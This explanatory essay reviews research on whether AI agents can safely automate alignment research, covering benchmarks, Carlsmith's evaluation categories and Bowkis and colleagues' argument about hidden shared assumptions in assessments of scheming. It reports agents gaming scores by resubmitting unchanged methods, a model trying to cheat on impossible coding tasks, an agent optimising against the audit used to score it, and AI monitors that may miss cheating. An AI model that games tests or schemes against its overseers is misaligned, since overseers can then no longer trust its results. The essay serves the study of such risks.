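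Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used a score that was harder to game. Their agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, looked for training methods that would reduce ten known failures, such as deception and giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and for each benchmark the researchers calculated

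share of the gap closed = (score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before).

They combined these shares with a geometric mean, which multiplies *n* numbers together and takes the *n*th root. If a method closes 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third, the ordinary average is 40% but the geometric mean is zero, so an agent can't succeed by neglecting any benchmark. The agents never saw the test questions, and the researchers disqualified methods that clearly damaged a model's general abilities. For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model's results on another benchmark that the agents didn't know about.

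Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers with experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the failures, allowing up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people couldn't test their ideas and revise them. For three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero while leaving general abilities intact, so the agents had little to beat on those three.

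The agents' result also benefited from luck, because it was the best of about 150 scored attempts. If all 150 methods were equally good and each measurement had a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points, the top method would appear about 5 points better than it was.

In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, this version scored 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour, while the released version scored 72%. A weaker model can therefore do useful work on a stronger one. But Sonnet 5 had been working to raise the early version's score on that same audit, so the 65% probably overstates how close it came to the released version.

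AI monitors found cheating in 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts. In most of these cases, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. None of the methods reported as best came from these attempts. Opus 4.8, which powered the agents, also confirmed the cases of cheating, so it may have missed cheating that exploited its own blind spots.

People could judge these results because they had written benchmarks for failures they already knew about. Chen and colleagues note that agents have nothing to optimise against when a failure is new or too rare to have a benchmark.

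### Judging by number, experiment or argument

These cases fit a division proposed by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*. He sorts research by how people can evaluate it:

| Kind of research | How people evaluate it | Example from alignment |
|---|---|---|
| "Number-go-up" | Check whether a measured quantity improved | Lowering a model's rate of deception on a benchmark |
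| "Normal science" | Compare it with experiments, or check the mathematics | Testing whether punishing a model for stating bad intentions stops the cheating or only hides it |
| "Conceptual research" | Think about it and argue | Judging a plan for making a system safe before anyone can test the plan |

The studies by Wen and Chen belong in the first row. The questions Kirgis and colleagues used mostly belong in the second, because the authors had to judge whether the experiments were well chosen and what they showed.

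The division depends on how research can be evaluated, not on how much skill it requires. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research, because physicists could check its mathematics and test its predictions. For example, it correctly accounted for a small drift in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory couldn't explain. Someone equally brilliant might work out whether a future AI system will try to deceive its developers. If nobody can test that conclusion before deciding whether to build the system, people can only evaluate the argument for it.

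An idea can move from one row to another. Debate between AI systems was a conceptual proposal in 2018, when language models were too weak to try it, but researchers have since tested it experimentally. Carlsmith's main concern is whether a test is available when people need to judge the idea.

He is fairly optimistic about automating research in the first two rows, since scientists have a good record of judging experiments and mathematics. He is more worried about conceptual research, because people in fields such as philosophy and politics still disagree after much argument. He proposes automating experimental alignment research first and using it to find better ways of evaluating the rest.

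In one such experiment, physicists from other fields would try to reproduce recent string theory results with the help of an AI system that hasn't seen them. String theorists could then judge whether they had succeeded. Researchers could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test which kinds of AI assistance let people find them. Because the answers are already known, both experiments could show whether an evaluation method works before anyone relies on it for questions whose answers are unknown.

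### Why an assessment could be wrong without anyone noticing

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute are less confident that this strategy would work. They consider a plan in which AI agents and human researchers study whether the next generation of agents will be safe. The work produces an overall assessment of how likely the next agent is to be scheming, meaning covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. If the risk looks low enough, the developer deploys the new agent, which then helps assess its own successor.

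Bowkis and colleagues argue that this process could produce a convincing but badly wrong assessment even if none of the agents doing the research is scheming. Their argument begins with fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria of success and on which competent judges may disagree. It concerns the fuzzy tasks on which people's judgement is systematically flawed. Many others cause no trouble. For example, people reliably recognise a picture of a bus, even though it is hard to define exactly what makes it one.

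They think alignment research has many tasks of this kind, because researchers can't safely observe how a powerful system behaves when it could do serious harm, which is what they most want to know. Researchers therefore test something safer, such as whether the system is honest in an invented scenario, and then have to judge how well the result applies to the real situation. Experts can be wrong about such questions for a long time. Most nineteenth-century physicists, for example, believed without good evidence that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether.

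Jan Leike replies that this kind of worry would apply to human researchers as well. If people can't tell good alignment proposals from bad ones, someone with a good proposal will struggle to convince anyone else to use it. This is a strong reply to people who would leave alignment research entirely to humans, but it doesn't show that automated research would succeed.

It also assumes that people can judge AI research as well as they judge human research. Carlsmith points out that people often know something about the author as well as the work. If they have good reason to think a colleague is trying to do good research, they can check the work less thoroughly. They may not have the same evidence about an AI system, and would then need to check its work more closely.

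Some of Leike's critics argue that far more alignment proposals look promising than would work. If 2²⁰⁰ texts would look promising to a reviewer and only 2¹⁰⁰ of those would work, a system that picked a promising text at random would almost never pick one that worked. But the same count applies to texts that people might write, so by this argument human researchers would almost never have a good idea either. The outcome depends on how the author searches and how proposals are reviewed. An author trying to be right will find different texts from one trying to win approval, and informed critics with plenty of time will reject many proposals that would pass a quick reading.

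Leike thinks unaided people probably could not reject every bad proposal. He is more optimistic about people who have AI systems to help them find flaws, so his case depends on how well that assistance works.

### Whether AI errors are harder to find

In the next step of the argument, mistakes on these tasks get into the research and stay there. Human research contains undetected mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect those in AI research to be harder to find, partly because training agents on reviewers' approval doesn't remove the mistakes that reviewers miss. Agents may also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might put a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would let the model being tested see what the test is for.

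The volume of AI research makes this worse, because reviewers will have less time for each piece of work. In the longer run, the best arguments for a system's safety may depend on concepts that no human understands, and reviewers would then be unable to find mistakes in them.

The evidence so far gives this part of the argument only partial support. Bowkis and colleagues cite a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of a set of impossible coding tasks, but they add that many such errors are still relatively easy to catch. In the shadow evaluations, the mistakes were obvious to the experts, and the agents dropped attractive claims that their results didn't support. Wen and colleagues' agents cheated in ways nobody had predicted, which fits the claim about unfamiliar mistakes, but the researchers caught them. None of these studies can measure how many mistakes went unnoticed.

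Leike was more optimistic in a 2026 essay, arguing that researchers can already measure progress in several areas of alignment, including scalable oversight and learning from weak supervisors. Jacob Pfau, who co-wrote the paper with Bowkis, responded that science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes and criticise one another, and that much of this correction would be lost if copies of one model did most of the research. Pfau added that even a routine coding task involves many small judgements, such as which results to plot and which patterns to mention, so reviewers can't isolate the parts that depend on judgement and check only those.

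Leike replied that people will keep evaluating the important results for some time, and can change the agents' instructions when they notice a shared error. He also thinks that most of the small judgements don't matter much. His reply is reasonable for errors that people notice, but Pfau is mainly worried about the errors they miss. Leike agreed that shared errors are a real concern, and that researchers have made little progress on improving models at fuzzy tasks.

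### Ten papers that share an assumption

An assessment can be badly wrong even if every paper behind it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that the next agent isn't scheming. The people who combine the papers don't know that all ten depend on the same assumption, which might be a theory that explains a model's behaviour by the character training taught it to play.

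Some invented figures show how much this can matter. Suppose the assessors start out thinking there is a 50% chance that the agent is scheming, and each of the ten papers reports a result that is twice as likely if the agent isn't scheming as if it is. If the papers are independent, the ten results together are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as likely if the agent isn't scheming, so the chance that it is scheming falls to about 0.1%.

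Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared assumption is false, and that the ten results say nothing about scheming if it is. The assessors should then conclude that

chance of scheming = 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50% ≈ 5.1%.

This is about fifty times the first estimate, even though none of the papers contains a mistake. A hundred more papers with the same assumption couldn't bring the figure below 5%, but if one good study of the assumption itself reduced the chance that it is false from 10% to 1%, the chance of scheming would fall to about 0.6%.

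Researchers can look for shared assumptions and test the ones they identify, such as two papers' reliance on the same technique. But Bowkis and colleagues expect many others to remain hidden, because the agents share their training, the reviewers share biases, and everyone may be working within the same theory. A new agent could also make several lines of evidence fail together, for example by learning to manipulate its own training in a way that all of them had ruled out.

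Methods such as debate divide a hard question into easier ones, but they don't solve this problem yet. People still have to judge some of the parts, and no existing method satisfactorily combines uncertain answers that depend on one another. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies. A second agent would read only those studies and try to predict the conclusions of the original research. If it succeeded, people would have much less to check and fewer hidden dependencies to account for.

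### No safe second try

Mistaken judgements don't usually stop science from making progress, because later experiments expose them. This correction works well in physics and less well in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research can't rely on it at all. If an assessment is too optimistic, the developer may deploy a misaligned system, and the first clear sign of the mistake could be a catastrophe.

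Engineers approve some things that they can't safely test to the point of failure. They understand materials and forces well enough to predict roughly how much weight a new bridge can carry without watching it collapse. Experiments on weaker AI systems might eventually provide a similar understanding. But that understanding might not apply to a new system, which, unlike a bridge, may be more capable than its engineers and able to do things that no earlier system could.

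Carlsmith finds some comfort in commercial incentives. Companies want AI systems to do biology, design products and plan business strategy, which can also be hard to evaluate, so they will put a lot of effort into evaluation methods that could help with alignment too. But he notes that a mistake in ordinary AI development may waste a training run, while a mistake about alignment could be much worse. Companies might also automate AI research long before biology, in which case the better methods could arrive too late.

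Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, doubts that companies need to solve the problem. People soon notice when code that cheated its tests doesn't work, or when a new head of marketing fails to bring in customers. He imagines an owner who gives an AI system $100,000 and promises it a reward if it turns the money into $1 billion. The owner would wait a year before giving the reward, while lawyers and accountants checked for anything illegal or underhand. The owner could automate a business this way without knowing how to judge the system's business decisions.

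Carlsmith anticipates this objection. Results that take years to arrive are scarce, so it is hard to train a system on them. Byrnes answers that people went to the Moon without practising on earlier Moon landings, and that an AI system able to pursue long-term goals wouldn't need such practice either.

If Byrnes is right, human evaluation does not generally limit what AI can do in the economy. That would make the outlook for alignment worse, because companies could earn enormous profits without learning to judge work whose flaws stay hidden. Byrnes counts alignment research, along with bridge design, as an exception to his argument, because failures in both come late and can be catastrophic.

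### Training on work that people can check

Bowkis and colleagues conclude that agents need to do hard-to-judge tasks well the first time. Ordinary human feedback can't teach them this, because people would sometimes reward the wrong answers. Developers could instead train agents on similar tasks that people can check and hope that the skill carries over. For example, an agent could learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests and then design a better test.

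Some people expect training on a wide range of checkable tasks to produce good judgement in general, including on tasks that people judge badly. Models have become good at some fuzzy tasks, such as writing, but this is weak evidence for that view, because people judge writing fairly well and developers could train models on it directly. In the honesty example, if the existing tests don't measure honesty, the agent will only learn to predict their results.

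Carlsmith suggests measuring how well a system's skill carries over to harder problems. Developers could sort physics problems into three levels of difficulty, where people can check answers at the first two levels but not the third. They would train a system on level 1 and test it on level 2. Good results would be some evidence that a system trained on the first two levels would do well on the third. This inference is weaker if level 3 requires something new, and it fails if the system behaves differently when it detects that nobody can check its work.

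Anthropic hopes that automated researchers can help here too. If they found much better ways for a strong model to learn from a weak supervisor, developers could use those methods to train agents to evaluate fuzzier research. But the one method the researchers have tried at full scale brought no clear improvement.

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield propose comprehension audits, which test whether the staff in charge of automated research can explain it. The audits would make it harder for a company to rely on arguments that none of its staff understand, or to approve more work than its staff can follow. They would also limit automated research to the speed at which people can understand it, which a company racing competitors may be reluctant to accept.

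An audit would be less useful for catching a false assumption that everyone shares. A nineteenth-century physicist could have passed one by explaining the aether well, because the auditors would have believed in it too.
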